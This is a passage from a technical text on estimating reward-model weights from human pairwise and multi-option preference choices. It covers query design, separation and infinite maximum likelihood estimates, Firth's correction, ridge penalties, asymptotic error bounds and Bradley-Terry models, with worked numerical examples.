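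If λ can be zero, the squared norm equals (1/n) Σ (h·aᵢ)², the average squared error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs the reader compared. An error that affects only rare comparisons adds little to this average.

Suppose m = 12 and both fitted weights are too low by 0.67. The predictions for {A, B} are exactly right, so the design-weighted error is √(12 × 0.67²/n). It is 0.023 at n = 10,000 and 0.0023 at n = 1,000,000, although neither weight has improved. To bound the ordinary length of h, the analyst has to divide the design-weighted error by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. With m fixed and n large, this eigenvalue is about m/(2n), so n cancels and the bound shrinks only as m grows.

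In general, λ can be zero only if Σ is invertible or the permitted weights have no component in the directions that the comparisons leave untested. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ to (d + ln(1/δ))/(B²γ²n). With this λ, the bound on the error in an untested direction is √2·CB, which is a multiple of the limit B that the analyst assumed before seeing any choices and does not shrink with more data.

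If Σ is invertible, the bound still limits the error in a particular prediction. For a new pair with feature difference a, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a) times the design-weighted error. For {C, D}, when m = 12 and n = 10,000, this factor is about 58, so a design-weighted error of 0.023 on the compared pairs allows an error of up to 1.33 on {C, D}. Such errors can cause policies trained on the fitted reward to fail.

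### Choosing the queries

An analyst who can choose the questions can prevent most of these problems. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of Σ, which minimises the volume of the approximate confidence region for the weights if all choices are equally noisy. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of Σ⁻¹, which minimises the sum of the weights' variances under the same assumption. The analyst can also maximise the smallest eigenvalue of Σ directly.

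If the only available queries are {A, B} and {A, C}, and a share f of them are {A, C}, the determinant is f(1 − f), so the D-optimal design splits the queries equally. The A-optimal value of f is 0.59, and the value that maximises the smallest eigenvalue is 0.60. The three designs are similar here, but *How exciting can a signal really be?* (Mareels, Bitmead and colleagues, 1987) uses a simple example from adaptive estimation to show that the D-optimal inputs can be quite different from those that maximise the smallest eigenvalue.

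These calculations use Σ instead of the information matrix because that matrix depends on choice probabilities the analyst does not yet know. Li and Xu show that this substitution loses at most a constant factor if the choices are not too predictable. Here, no compared pair has odds more lopsided than 3 to 1, so the average information lies between Σ/12 and Σ/4.

Li and Xu also define the coherence of a design, which measures how evenly the queries cover the feature space:

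μ = the largest value of aᵀΣ⁻¹a / d over the queried pairs

The average of aᵀΣ⁻¹a over all the queries is d, so μ is at least 1, and it equals 1 when every queried pair is equally well covered. In one example, the comparisons {C, D} and {A, B} have feature differences (1, 1) and (1, −1). With one query of each, Σ is the identity matrix and μ = 1. If one query compares C with D and the other n − 1 compare A with B, μ rises to n/2.

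Coherence provably limits how accurate any estimator can be. For any estimator, there are weights in the permitted range for which, with probability at least 1/4, its estimate of some queried pair's reward difference is off by √(μd/n) or more, provided the range is wide enough to allow an error that large. If the two queries are asked equally often, this error is √(2/n). If {C, D} is asked only once, the error is 1 for every n, which is enough to make the predicted odds wrong by a factor of 2.7.

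Li and Xu use an exchange algorithm to find a balanced design. It starts from some allocation of queries and swaps one query for another as long as a swap increases the determinant. For any budget of at least d queries, the resulting design has a coherence below 2. The analyst can then repeat the whole block of queries, which increases n without changing μ.

Offering more than two options can also make each choice slightly more informative. With n choices from {A, B, C}, the variances of the two fitted weights are about 8/n and 9/n, compared with 10.7/n and 9/n when n pairwise choices are split equally between {A, C} and {B, C}.

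Active learning picks queries one at a time. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair that maximises aᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹a, which is the pair that past comparisons cover worst. This is a greedy version of D-optimal design, because adding aaᵀ to a matrix G multiplies its determinant by 1 + aᵀG⁻¹a. After 100 comparisons of A with B, and with λ = 0.01, the score is about 1 for {A, B}, 50 for {A, C} and 200 for {C, D}. The next query would therefore be {C, D}, or either {A, C} or {B, C} if D were unavailable.

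The score depends on the features of earlier queries but not on the reader's answers. If λ is fixed and the list of candidate pairs does not depend on the answers either, the analyst could work out the whole sequence in advance, and the weaker condition for fixed designs applies. Weighting each pair by p(1 − p) under the current fit can save queries by avoiding questions whose answers are almost certain, but it makes the data adaptive, so the weaker condition no longer applies.

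According to *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm* (2023), the general consistency theorems do not establish whether particular adaptive schemes satisfy their conditions. The paper credits Pronzato (2010) with the first analysis of the greedy D-optimal rule that uses current estimates. That analysis assumed a finite set of possible queries and "saturated identifiability", meaning that any d distinct queries would determine all d weights. Preference queries can easily violate saturated identifiability. With three features, queries with feature differences (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are distinct but give no information about the third weight.

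With language models, the observed choices must cover far more directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) connects adaptive querying for these models with experimental design, and describes reward models that are linear in features taken from the language model. Mistral 7B has 4,096 such features, and LLaMA 70B has 8,192. Even with the features held fixed, a developer needs at least that many linearly independent comparisons to determine all the weights, and many more comparisons to estimate them well.

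Training can also reduce the variety of the comparisons. If a language model learns to cite sources in nearly every response, fewer pairs of its responses will differ in whether they cite sources. Once none do, the information about the weight on sources stops growing, as it did after 12 choices from {A, C}. The developer can prevent this by keeping some unsourced responses in the comparisons.

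## When the log loss has no finite minimiser

Even with well-chosen queries, a particular sample can leave the log loss without a minimum. Suppose the reader makes ten choices from {A, B, C} and picks A six times, B four times and C never. The formula for the fitted weights, (ln(nA/nC), ln(nB/nC)), then divides by zero. To see what happens to the loss, set the weights to (t + ln 1.5, t), which makes the model's odds of A against B match the observed 6 to 4. The log loss is then

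0.673 + ln(1 + 0.4 exp(−t))

The log loss equals 1.009 at t = 0 and 0.676 at t = 5, and keeps falling towards 0.673 as t grows. No finite weights reach 0.673, because they would have to give C a probability of exactly zero.

This pattern is called separation. It differs from a lack of identifiability because the choice set {A, B, C} determines both weights, and a single pick of C would make the fitted weights finite.

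### Complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap

*On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) sorts samples into three kinds. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) extends the classification to larger choice sets, rankings and several other kinds of data. For each rejected option in an observed choice, the winning difference, s, is the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's.

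- Under complete separation, some direction v has v·s > 0 for every winning difference.
- Under quasi-complete separation, no direction does that, but some v has v·s ≥ 0 for every winning difference and v·s > 0 for at least one.
- Under overlap, every v that changes any of the model's predictions for these choices has v·s < 0 for at least one winning difference.

In the running example, the kind of sample depends only on how many of the three answers the reader has picked at least once. If the reader picks A every time, the winning differences are (1, −1) and (1, 0). Both have a positive product with v = (2, 1), so the sample is completely separated and the loss falls towards zero along v. If the reader has picked A and B but never C, the winning differences are (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their products with (1, 1) are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so separation is quasi-complete. If the reader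 has picked all three answers, every winning difference appears along with its negative, so the sample overlaps.

Sablica and colleagues prove that a finite minimiser exists if and only if the sample overlaps. Suppose first that some direction v separates the sample. Moving from any weights w to w + v never lowers a chosen option's reward relative to a rejected one's, and raises it in at least one case. This lowers the loss, so no finite w is a minimiser.

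Now suppose that the sample overlaps and the weights are identifiable. For each v of length 1, the smallest product v·s is negative. This minimum varies continuously with v, so there is a positive c for which it is at most −c for every such v. At weights of length ℓ, at least one rejected option therefore has a reward at least cℓ higher than the option the person chose. The model gives that choice a probability below exp(−cℓ), which adds at least cℓ/n to the log loss. The loss rises without limit in every direction and therefore has a finite minimiser.

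The same criterion holds if the noise is normal instead of Gumbel, or correlated between options, so switching to one of these distributions will not give a separated sample a finite minimiser. Noise with a limited range can be an exception, because the probability of a choice may reach 1 at finite weights. Adding choices to a separated sample can make it overlap, but if a sample already overlaps and the weights are identifiable from it, adding choices cannot make it separated.

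### How often separation happens

The chance that the reader has left at least one answer unpicked is 18% after 10 choices, 2.6% after 20 and about 0.01% after 50. Nearly all of these cases are quasi-complete, since the chance that the reader has picked the same answer every time is only 0.1% after 10 choices.

Strong preferences make separation much more common. If the weights were four times as large, the exponentials of the rewards would be 81, 16 and 1, and the reader would pick C once in 98 choices on average. A sample of 100 choices would then miss C 36% of the time. To bring the chance of separation below 5%, an analyst would need 293 choices from this reader, compared with 17 from the original one.

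The probability of separation goes to zero as n grows, but at every sample size there is some chance that the fitted weights are infinite, which makes their average error infinite. Li and Xu therefore bound the error with high probability instead of on average.

### Ford's condition for paired comparisons

The criterion is simpler when the data are pairwise and each item has its own score. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores minimise the log loss if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, also credit Zermelo's 1929 paper with this result.

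Suppose the reader compares each pair of A, B and C once. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the chain closes and a finite minimiser exists. A closed chain occurs with probability (3/5)(2/3)(1/4) in this direction and (2/5)(1/3)(3/4) in the other, or 20% in total. Each answer then has one win and one loss, so both fitted weights are zero and show no preference. In the other 80% of cases, one answer beats both of the others, so no chain leads back to it and the fitted weights are infinite.

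Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use chains of wins to determine what can still be estimated from a separated sample. If chains run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only from i to j, the fitted probability that i beats j is 1. If no chain runs either way, the data allow any probability. An analyst can set aside the comparisons with a fitted probability of 1 and fit finite scores to the rest. In the sample of six A's and four B's, this leaves the odds of A against B at 6 to 4, so w₁ − w₂ can still be estimated as 0.41.

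Shared features make Ford's condition stricter than necessary. If the reader compares only A with B and C with D, no chain links the two pairs. Yet both weights have finite estimates once each answer has won at least once, because the winning differences are then (1, −1), (1, 1) and their negatives. Butler and Whelan find a similar complication when the item shown first, or the team playing at home, has an advantage. This advantage adds one weight shared by all the comparisons, and searching for chains is no longer enough to determine whether the estimates are finite.

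### A test by linear programming

A general test has to search for a separating direction. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly:

maximise Σ v·s, with v·s ≥ 0 for every winning difference s and −1 ≤ vⱼ ≤ 1 for every feature j

The maximum is zero if the sample overlaps and positive if it is separated. For the sample of six A's and four B's, the differences (1, −1) and (−1, 1) force v₁ = v₂, and the maximum occurs at v = (1, 1). If the reader then picks C once, the new differences (−1, 0) and (0, −1) force both entries of v to be zero or less, so only v = (0, 0) remains and the maximum is zero.

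Kjell Konis's 2007 thesis, *Linear programming algorithms for detecting separated data in binary logistic regression models*, developed a test of this kind for pairwise data. In Konis's simulations the test took about as long as fitting the model, so there is little reason to skip it. The most reliable version tests for evidence of overlap instead, by solving the dual problem. Sablica and colleagues describe this evidence as a set of positive multipliers, one for each winning difference, such that the multiplied differences add up to zero. No such multipliers exist in the separated sample, because nothing in it cancels (1, 0) and (0, 1).

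Rounding can make a test for quasi-complete separation give the wrong answer, because some of the products v·s must equal exactly zero. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) therefore provides R software that can run the test in exact fractions and that reports which observations and features are involved. An analyst who can ask more questions can use this report to choose them. In the example, choices from {B, C} would help most, because the reader picks C from that pair a third of the time. Ten more of them would leave the sample separated with probability 1.7%, compared with 16% for ten more choices from {A, B, C}.

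### What a program prints if nobody checks

Under complete separation, the search for a minimum tends to fail visibly. Quasi-complete separation is more dangerous because, as Konis found, the search tends to meet its stopping rule before anything looks wrong. In the sample without C, raising both weights together lowers the loss at a rate equal to the model's probability of C. A program that stops when this rate falls below 10⁻⁶ reports weights of about (13.3, 12.9), and one that stops at 10⁻⁸ reports (17.9, 17.5). The sizes of these weights depend on the tolerance the programmer chose and are not evidence about the reader.

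Kosmidis and Schumacher (2020), in *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression*, show the same thing in data from 79 patients with endometrial cancer. R's standard fitting function stopped after 17 steps and gave one coefficient as 18.19, with a standard error of 1,716. A linear program showed that the coefficient was infinite. They also describe a check that refits the model with more and more steps. The standard error of the infinite coefficient grew to 23 million times its initial value, while the other standard errors less than doubled.

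A huge standard error can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion. Rusch and colleagues used a survey of 659 people to model who visited a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited, so the fee's coefficient was infinite. R printed 15.98 with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, without a warning. An analyst might conclude that the fee doesn't matter and remove it, even though paying it perfectly predicted a visit. When Rusch and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the visit probability instead, the coefficient was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, which looks normal. The program printed warnings this time but did not store them with the fitted model.

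Other packages handle separation differently. SAS treats the sample as overlapping if its search converges within eight steps, and otherwise checks for predicted probabilities close to 1. Stata warns the user, then by default removes the predictors and observations involved and fits the model to the rest. In reward learning, Stata may therefore remove a feature that the person making the choices cares about strongly.

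### Remedies and their limits

If separation occurs only because the sample is small, the simplest remedy is to collect more data. Rusch and colleagues advise against dropping the feature that causes separation, because it is often highly predictive and omitting it would bias the remaining weights. The other common remedies change the minimisation so that it always has a finite solution. Whether they keep the estimate consistent depends on how their influence changes with n.

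**Bounded weights.** If the analyst allows only weights up to some maximum length, the log loss has a minimum among them. As in Wald's theorem, the estimate is consistent if the permitted set contains w*. In a separated sample, however, the bound largely determines the estimate. For six A's and four B's, the estimate is (3.73, 3.32) with a maximum length of 5 and (7.27, 6.87) with a maximum length of 10.

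A ridge penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the average log loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The sum has exactly one minimiser for any positive λ. The estimate is consistent if λ goes to zero as n grows, because, with probability tending to 1, the average log loss outside any given sphere around w* exceeds its value at w* by a fixed margin. Once λ‖w*‖² is smaller than that margin, the minimiser must lie inside the sphere.

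With a fixed λ, the estimate converges to the wrong weights. Suppose the reader only chooses between A and C, and the analyst adds 0.05w² to the average loss. In the limit, the derivative of the penalised loss is zero where

1/(1 + exp(−w)) − 3/4 + 0.1w = 0

which gives w = 0.737 instead of 1.099. The model then predicts that the reader picks A 68% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. Larger weights shrink proportionally more. If the true weight were 4.39, four times as large, the estimate would converge to 1.58.

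Some programs add the penalty to the average loss and others add it to the total. A fixed penalty on the total loss is equivalent to a penalty on the average loss with weight proportional to 1/n, so it vanishes as the sample grows. A Bayesian analyst who gives each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and reports the most probable weights, is adding ‖w‖²/(2n) to the average loss. At n = 10 this equals the fixed penalty of 0.05‖w‖², but at n = 1,000 it is a hundred times smaller.

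**Firth's correction.** David Firth's 1993 method minimises

L(w) − (1/(2n)) ln det H(w)

where H(w) is the matrix of second derivatives of the log loss. As the weights grow, the choices become predictable, H(w) approaches a singular matrix and the penalty rises without limit. For choices from {A, B, C}, the determinant is the product of the three choice probabilities. The correction therefore has the same effect as adding 1/2 to each count. Counts of 6, 4 and 0 become 6.5, 4.5 and 0.5, and the weights are ln 13 = 2.57 and ln 9 = 2.20.

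Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that for pairwise data with identifiable weights, this penalty always gives finite estimates and pulls the predictions towards equal probabilities. Li and Xu point out that the penalised loss is generally not convex, so the convexity argument for consistency does not apply directly. But if the features are bounded, the determinant has an upper limit, so far from w* the penalty can lower the loss by at most a constant divided by n. As n grows, this becomes too small to offset the fixed margin by which the log loss there exceeds its value at w*, so the estimate is consistent.

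The table compares the remedies on the sample of six A's and four B's, and gives the limit of each as the number of choices from {A, B, C} grows. The true weights are (1.10, 0.69).

| Method | Weights from counts 6, 4, 0 | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | None | (1.10, 0.69) |
| Length at most 5 | (3.73, 3.32) | (1.10, 0.69) |
| Fixed penalty 0.05‖w‖² | (1.06, 0.66) | (0.58, 0.23) |
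| Vanishing penalty ‖w‖²/(2n) | (1.06, 0.66) | (1.10, 0.69) |
| Firth's correction | (2.57, 2.20) | (1.10, 0.69) |

The ridge estimates from ten choices are close to the truth only because the penalty happens to suit weights of about this size. The fixed penalty also distorts the ratio of the weights in the limit, from 1.58 to about 2.5. All the finite estimates in the middle column depend heavily on the analyst's choice of method, since the sample sets no upper limit on the weights. Separation therefore still matters when an estimate is finite, and the linear program is worth running even with a penalty.

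### How many choices are enough

Near-certain comparisons make separation more likely, and many theorems exclude them by assuming that the odds in every comparison stay below a fixed limit. Bong and Rinaldo drop this assumption for models with a separate score for each of q items. They show that Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√q if the smallest eigenvalue of the total information matrix for the scores is at least 2 ln q, ignoring the direction in which all scores rise by the same amount.

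For example, if 1,000 players each meet every other player once, the theorem allows odds of up to 70 to 1 between the strongest and the weakest, with at most a 6.3% chance that finite scores don't exist. If an organiser chooses the matches, only the odds in those matches affect the information, so very unequal players need not meet. But the bound is no use with four items or fewer, because 2/√q is then at least 1. It therefore can't help a reader who is comparing three answers, however many choices the reader makes.

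Li and Xu prove a corresponding result for pairwise choices with shared features and a fixed list of queries. A unique finite minimiser exists with high probability if

n ≥ C ρ³ μ d^(3/2) (ln q)³

where d is the number of weights, q is the number of options, ρ is the longest true odds in any queried comparison, μ is the coherence of the design and C is an unspecified constant. The theorem shows how the requirement scales, but without C it can't give a sample size. The factor ρ³ is 27 when the longest odds are 3 to 1, and over 500,000 when they are 81 to 1.

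Their simulations suggest that far fewer choices can be enough for a finite minimiser to exist. For each sample size, they simulated 3,000 sets of answers to a near-D-optimal list of queries and tested for separation with Konis's method. With 50 randomly generated features, most samples of up to 150 choices had no finite minimiser. A finite minimiser became almost certain to exist before n reached 50^(3/2), about 354.

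Li and Xu also based a simulation on a survey in which university employees in California chose between flights. The model's 24 features combined price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether the flight was non-stop with facts about the traveller. Li and Xu fitted weights to the survey answers using Firth's correction, rescaled the weights so that the longest odds were about 20 to 1, and used them to simulate new choices. Almost all samples of 24 to 48 choices were separated, but with about 192 choices a finite minimiser was nearly certain.

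At 192 choices, however, the typical error in the fitted weights was still well above the theoretical minimum. Firth's correction was more stable in small samples, and Li and Xu recommend it as the default for problems of this kind. Their comparison gave the plain estimate an advantage, because they averaged its error only over the samples in which it existed, but averaged the error of Firth's correction over all 3,000.

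## How fast the weights converge and how to state their uncertainty

Even when the fitted weights are finite, they can be far from w*. If the number of features is fixed, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is approximately normally distributed, so an analyst can attach a margin of error to each weight.

### Why the error is approximately normal

The gradient of the log loss is zero at ŵ. A first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient around w* gives

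0 = ∇L(ŵ) ≈ ∇L(w*) + H(ŵ − w*), and so ŵ − w* ≈ −H⁻¹∇L(w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log loss at w*. The gradient at w* is an average of n terms of the form m − φ(x), the feature vector that the model expects minus the one the person chose. If the softmax model is correct, each term has mean zero, and the average covariance of the terms is the information matrix, written J here. By the central limit theorem, ∇L(w*) is therefore approximately normal with covariance J/n. H approaches J as well, because J is also the curvature of the population loss. The covariance of ŵ − w* is then approximately

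J⁻¹ (J/n) J⁻¹ = J⁻¹/n

The cancellation requires the gradient's covariance matrix to equal the curvature matrix, which it generally doesn't if the choice model is wrong.

For choices from {A, B, C}, J is [[1/4, −1/6], [−1/6, 2/9]]. Its determinant is 1/36, and its inverse is

J⁻¹ = [[8, 6], [6, 9]]

With 3,600 choices, the standard errors of the two weights are √(8/3600) = 0.047 and √(9/3600) = 0.05.

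The explicit formula for the fitted weights provides a check on J⁻¹/n. The variance of a log ratio of counts, such as ln(nA/nC), is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the two expected counts. The expected counts for A, B and C are n/2, n/3 and n/6, so the variances are approximately 2/n + 6/n = 8/n for ŵ₁ and 3/n + 6/n = 9/n for ŵ₂. Both weights use the count for C, so their covariance is approximately 6/n, which matches the off-diagonal entry of J⁻¹/n.

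The off-diagonal entry affects the variance of any combination of the two weights. The variance of a·ŵ is aᵀJ⁻¹a/n, which gives 5/n for ŵ₁ − ŵ₂ and 29/n for ŵ₁ + ŵ₂. After 3,600 choices, the standard error is 0.037 for the difference and 0.090 for the sum. The predicted probability that this reader prefers D to C depends on the sum and has a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.88.

The excess loss depends on the square of the error in the weights, so it shrinks faster than that error does. Its average is about d/(2n), which in the example is 0.017 nats at 60 choices and 0.0003 nats at 3,600.

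### The Cramér-Rao bound

No unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than J⁻¹/n. The proof is short for a single weight w. Let T be an estimator whose expected value is w whatever w is, and let s be the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to w. Differentiating both sides of E[T] = w shows that the covariance of T and s is 1. The variance of s is nJ, and a squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so

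1 ≤ Var(T) · nJ

which is the Cramér-Rao bound. With several weights, the same argument shows that the variance of an unbiased estimate of a·w is at least aᵀJ⁻¹a/n. The fitted weights reach this bound in the limit, so statisticians call them asymptotically efficient.

A biased estimator can beat the bound for some true weights. A program that always prints (1, 1) has no variance at all, and does very well for a reader whose weights happen to be close to (1, 1). Li and Xu therefore also prove a minimax bound, which concerns the worst case over a range of true weights and covers biased estimators too. For pairwise choices, whatever estimator the analyst uses, some weights in the permitted range give a squared error of at least

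tr(Σ⁻¹) / (16n)

with probability at least 1/15, once n is large enough. Here Σ is the average of aaᵀ over the queried feature differences, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If the reader compares A with B and C with D equally often, the bound is 0.125/n, while the fitted weights have a mean squared error of about 12.3/n. The constant is thus very loose, but the bound depends on n and on the choice of queries in the same way as the actual error. The permitted range has to be limited. If the odds in the queried comparisons can be arbitrarily long, the worst-case error of every estimator is infinite.

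### Larger weights need more data

A person with strong preferences makes predictable choices, which carry little information about the weights. If the reader compares only A with C, the variance of ŵ₁ is (exp(w₁) + 2 + exp(−w₁))/n. The table shows how many comparisons are needed as the true weight doubles.

| True weight on sources | P(A) from {A, C} | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 | Choices for a standard error of 10% of the weight |
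|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 533 | 442 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 1,111 | 230 |
| 4.39 | 0.988 | 8,301 | 430 |
| 8.79 | 0.9998 | 656,300 | 8,496 |

As a weight grows, estimating it to within an absolute error of 0.1 takes steadily more observed choices. But the same absolute error is a smaller fraction of a larger weight, so a given relative precision takes the fewest choices when the weight is moderately large.

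Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that the best pairwise comparisons have a large feature difference but an outcome that is not too close to certain. When an analyst can adjust the size of the difference, say by varying the number of sources, the information p(1 − p)a² is largest at a reward difference of 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time. Questions on which the person is evenly split are therefore not the most useful for measuring how large a weight is. The analyst needs a rough idea of the weight beforehand to find that point of greatest information.

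### Rankings and pairs

A reader who ranks all three answers gives more information than one who only names a favourite. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices in which the reader picks the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, labellers ranked K responses to each prompt. The developers then split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs.

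Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge, but the full ranking likelihood has a smaller asymptotic variance. The running example shows how large the difference is when the reader ranks {A, B, C} n times.

| Data and method | n × variance of ŵ₁ | n × variance of ŵ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 8 | 9 |
| Rankings split into pairs | 4.41 | 4.24 |
| Full ranking likelihood | 4.20 | 3.97 |

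A ranking gives about twice as much information about the weights as a choice of favourite. Splitting the rankings into pairs loses little of that gain here, since the analyst would need only 5% more rankings to match the full likelihood's precision on the first weight and 7% more on the second. The split also relies on the fact that each pair in a Plackett-Luce ranking, taken alone, follows the Bradley-Terry model.

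### Bias and finite samples

The normal approximation ignores the curvature of the gradient itself, which makes the fitted weights slightly biased. In the example, the average of ln nA is below ln(n/2) by about (1 − 1/2)/(2n · 1/2), and the corresponding shortfall is larger for rarer answers. The leading bias of ŵ₁ is therefore

(1/(2n)) (1/P(C) − 1/P(A)) = (6 − 2)/(2n) = 2/n

and that of ŵ₂ is 1.5/n, leaving aside the rare samples with infinite estimates. Both weights come out too large on average. At 60 choices the bias of ŵ₁ is 0.033, compared with a standard error of 0.37, so it hardly matters. Firth's correction removes this leading term.

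Bias becomes a serious problem when there are many features. Li and Xu split the error of the fitted weights into the random error −H⁻¹∇L(w*), a bias that shrinks like 1/n, and a remainder. To see the effect of d, consider the error in the predicted reward difference for a queried pair. If one ignores logarithms and factors that depend on the longest odds, the bounds on the first two parts are of the order of

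√(μd/n) for the random error and μd^(3/2)/n for the bias

where μ is the coherence of the design. The second bound is smaller than the first only if n exceeds μd². So about d² choices may be necessary before the standard formula describes the error of every such prediction.

Fewer choices, on the order of d^1.5, are enough for the excess loss to be close to its best possible rate of d/n. This is the same scale needed for finite weights to exist. For the overall length of the error vector, the requirement is between d^1.5 and d². It is lowest if all directions are about equally hard to measure, and highest if one badly measured direction accounts for most of the error. A nearly singular information matrix makes the error large, but the formula still needs at most on the order of d² choices to become accurate.

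For 50 features, d^1.5 is 354 and d² is 2,500. For a reward that is linear in the 4,096 features of Mistral 7B, these values are about 262,000 and 16.8 million. As with the existence theorem, they are only scales and can't be read as sample sizes.

Li and Xu simulated a difficult case with 50 features, in which one direction was about fifty times harder to measure than the others and the true weights pointed almost entirely along it. Among samples with a finite minimiser, the error started far above the Cramér-Rao bound, mainly because of the remainder. The remainder fell below the bias at about 450 choices. Between 450 and 900 choices, the total error fell at about the same rate as the bias, and it nearly matched the bound only from about 1,650 choices onward. Those 1,650 choices amount to 33 per weight, which is well below d² choices in total (2,500) but more than four times d^1.5 (about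 354).

Firth's correction did better, approaching the bound as the sample grew beyond 450. In the simulation based on the flight survey, it nearly matched the bound at 576 choices. Li and Xu conjecture that it needs only about d^1.5 choices to be as accurate as any estimator can be, up to constants and logarithms, but they know of no proof.

### When the number of features grows with the data

Large-sample theory usually holds the number of features d fixed while the number of choices n grows. An analyst with 800 features and 4,000 choices may get a better approximation by letting both grow with d/n held at 0.2. In that limit, the fitted weights are not consistent, even if the model is correct and every sample has a finite minimiser.

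In this regime, a finite minimiser may not exist. Suppose the person chooses between pairs at random, so that w* = 0, and any d of the feature differences are linearly independent. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the probability of separation equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is exactly one half when n = 2d. With 100 features, it is 93% at 180 choices and 9% at 220. The change gets more abrupt as d grows, and in the limit a finite minimiser exists if d/n is below 1/2 but not if it is above.

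Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur extended this threshold to nonzero weights for normally distributed features. The analyst needs more choices per weight when preferences are stronger. If the true log-odds have a standard deviation of √5 (about 2.24), the threshold under their formula is a d/n of about 0.33, or just over three choices per weight.

Even when the fitted weights are finite, they can be badly wrong. In *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2019), Sur and Candès consider 4,000 observations and 800 features, again with log-odds that have a standard deviation of √5. An eighth of the true weights are 10, an eighth are −10 and the rest are zero. On average, the fitted weights are 1.5 times their true values, so a weight of 10 is estimated at about 15. Their standard deviation is also larger than the classical formula predicts, at 4.74 instead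 of 2.66. For a weight whose true value is zero, a 95% interval based on the classical figure would contain zero only about 73% of the time.

Collecting more data does not reduce the inflation if the analyst adds features at the same rate. Since the same factor inflates all the weights, their ratios are right on average, but the model's predicted probabilities are too extreme. If the factor is 1.5, a true preference of 75% (log-odds of 1.10) becomes a predicted 84%. Sur and Candès show how to correct for the inflation, which depends on d/n and on the strength of the preferences. They estimate that strength by drawing smaller and smaller subsamples until separation appears.

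### A new weight for every item

Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao showed in 1999 that Bradley-Terry scores can be consistent even though every new item adds its own score, a case the convergence theorem did not cover. Yan (2025) describes their result in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*. There are q players, and every pair meets a fixed number of times as q grows. If the true scores stay within a fixed range, the largest error among the fitted scores is of order √(ln q / q).

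If each pair of q players meets once, there are about q²/2 comparisons, so the square of the number of weights, d², is about twice the sample size, n. Theorems that require d²/n to vanish therefore don't apply. The scores converge anyway because each comparison involves only two of them and every player takes part in q − 1 comparisons. For equally strong players, the standard error of a score is about 2/√q, or 0.2 with 100 players and 0.063 with 1,000. Later work doesn't require every pair to meet, and covers players matched at random with a probability that falls as q grows. But if each new item takes part in only a fixed number of comparisons, as a language model's answers usually do, its separate score never becomes precise, and only features shared between answers can provide that precision.

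Yan adds weights for circumstances of the match, such as which team plays at home. These weights converge faster than the scores because every match provides information about them, and their standard errors shrink like 1/q. Their bias also shrinks like 1/q, so it never becomes small relative to the standard error, and ordinary confidence intervals stay off-centre however many teams there are. Economists call this the incidental parameter problem.

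Suppose all teams are equally strong, each pair plays once, every team has as many home games as away games, and the home team wins 75% of the time. By Yan's formula, the fitted home advantage is then too large by 0.82 standard errors on average. The true weight is 1.10, and with 100 teams the bias is 0.027 and the standard error is 0.033. The estimate is accurate, but a nominal 95% interval contains the true weight only about 87% of the time. Yan estimates the bias by putting the fitted values into the formula, then subtracts it. The scores don't need this correction because their standard errors are much larger.

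The same problem could affect a leaderboard of language models that gives each model its own score and adds a weight for the answer shown first.

### Confidence intervals in practice

The true information matrix is unknown, so the analyst computes it at the fitted weights. For the 60 choices (27 A's, 21 B's and 12 C's), the standard errors are √(1/27 + 1/12) = 0.35 for the weight on sources and √(1/21 + 1/12) = 0.36 for the weight on brevity. The 95% intervals, the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, are 0.13 to 1.49 for sources and −0.15 to 1.27 for brevity. Only the first interval excludes zero, so 60 choices are enough to show that this reader likes sources, but not that the reader likes brevity. Narrowing the margins to ±0.1 would take about 3,070 choices for the first weight and 3,460 for the second.

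These intervals are useless for separated samples, but an interval based on the log loss is still somewhat useful. It contains every value at which fixing a weight and refitting the others raises the total log loss by at most 1.92. In the sample of six A's, four B's and no C's, it includes all values of w₁ above 0.97 and all values of w₂ above 0.48, correctly setting no upper limit on either weight. Its 95% coverage is approximate because there are only ten choices.

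**Clustering.** The formula J⁻¹/n assumes independent choices, while most preference data sets contain many choices from each annotator. An annotator who misreads the instructions or has unusual tastes will affect all of their choices in a similar way. To allow for this, the analyst adds up the gradient terms m − φ(x) for each annotator k, evaluated at ŵ, and calls the sum gₖ. The estimated covariance of the fitted weights is then

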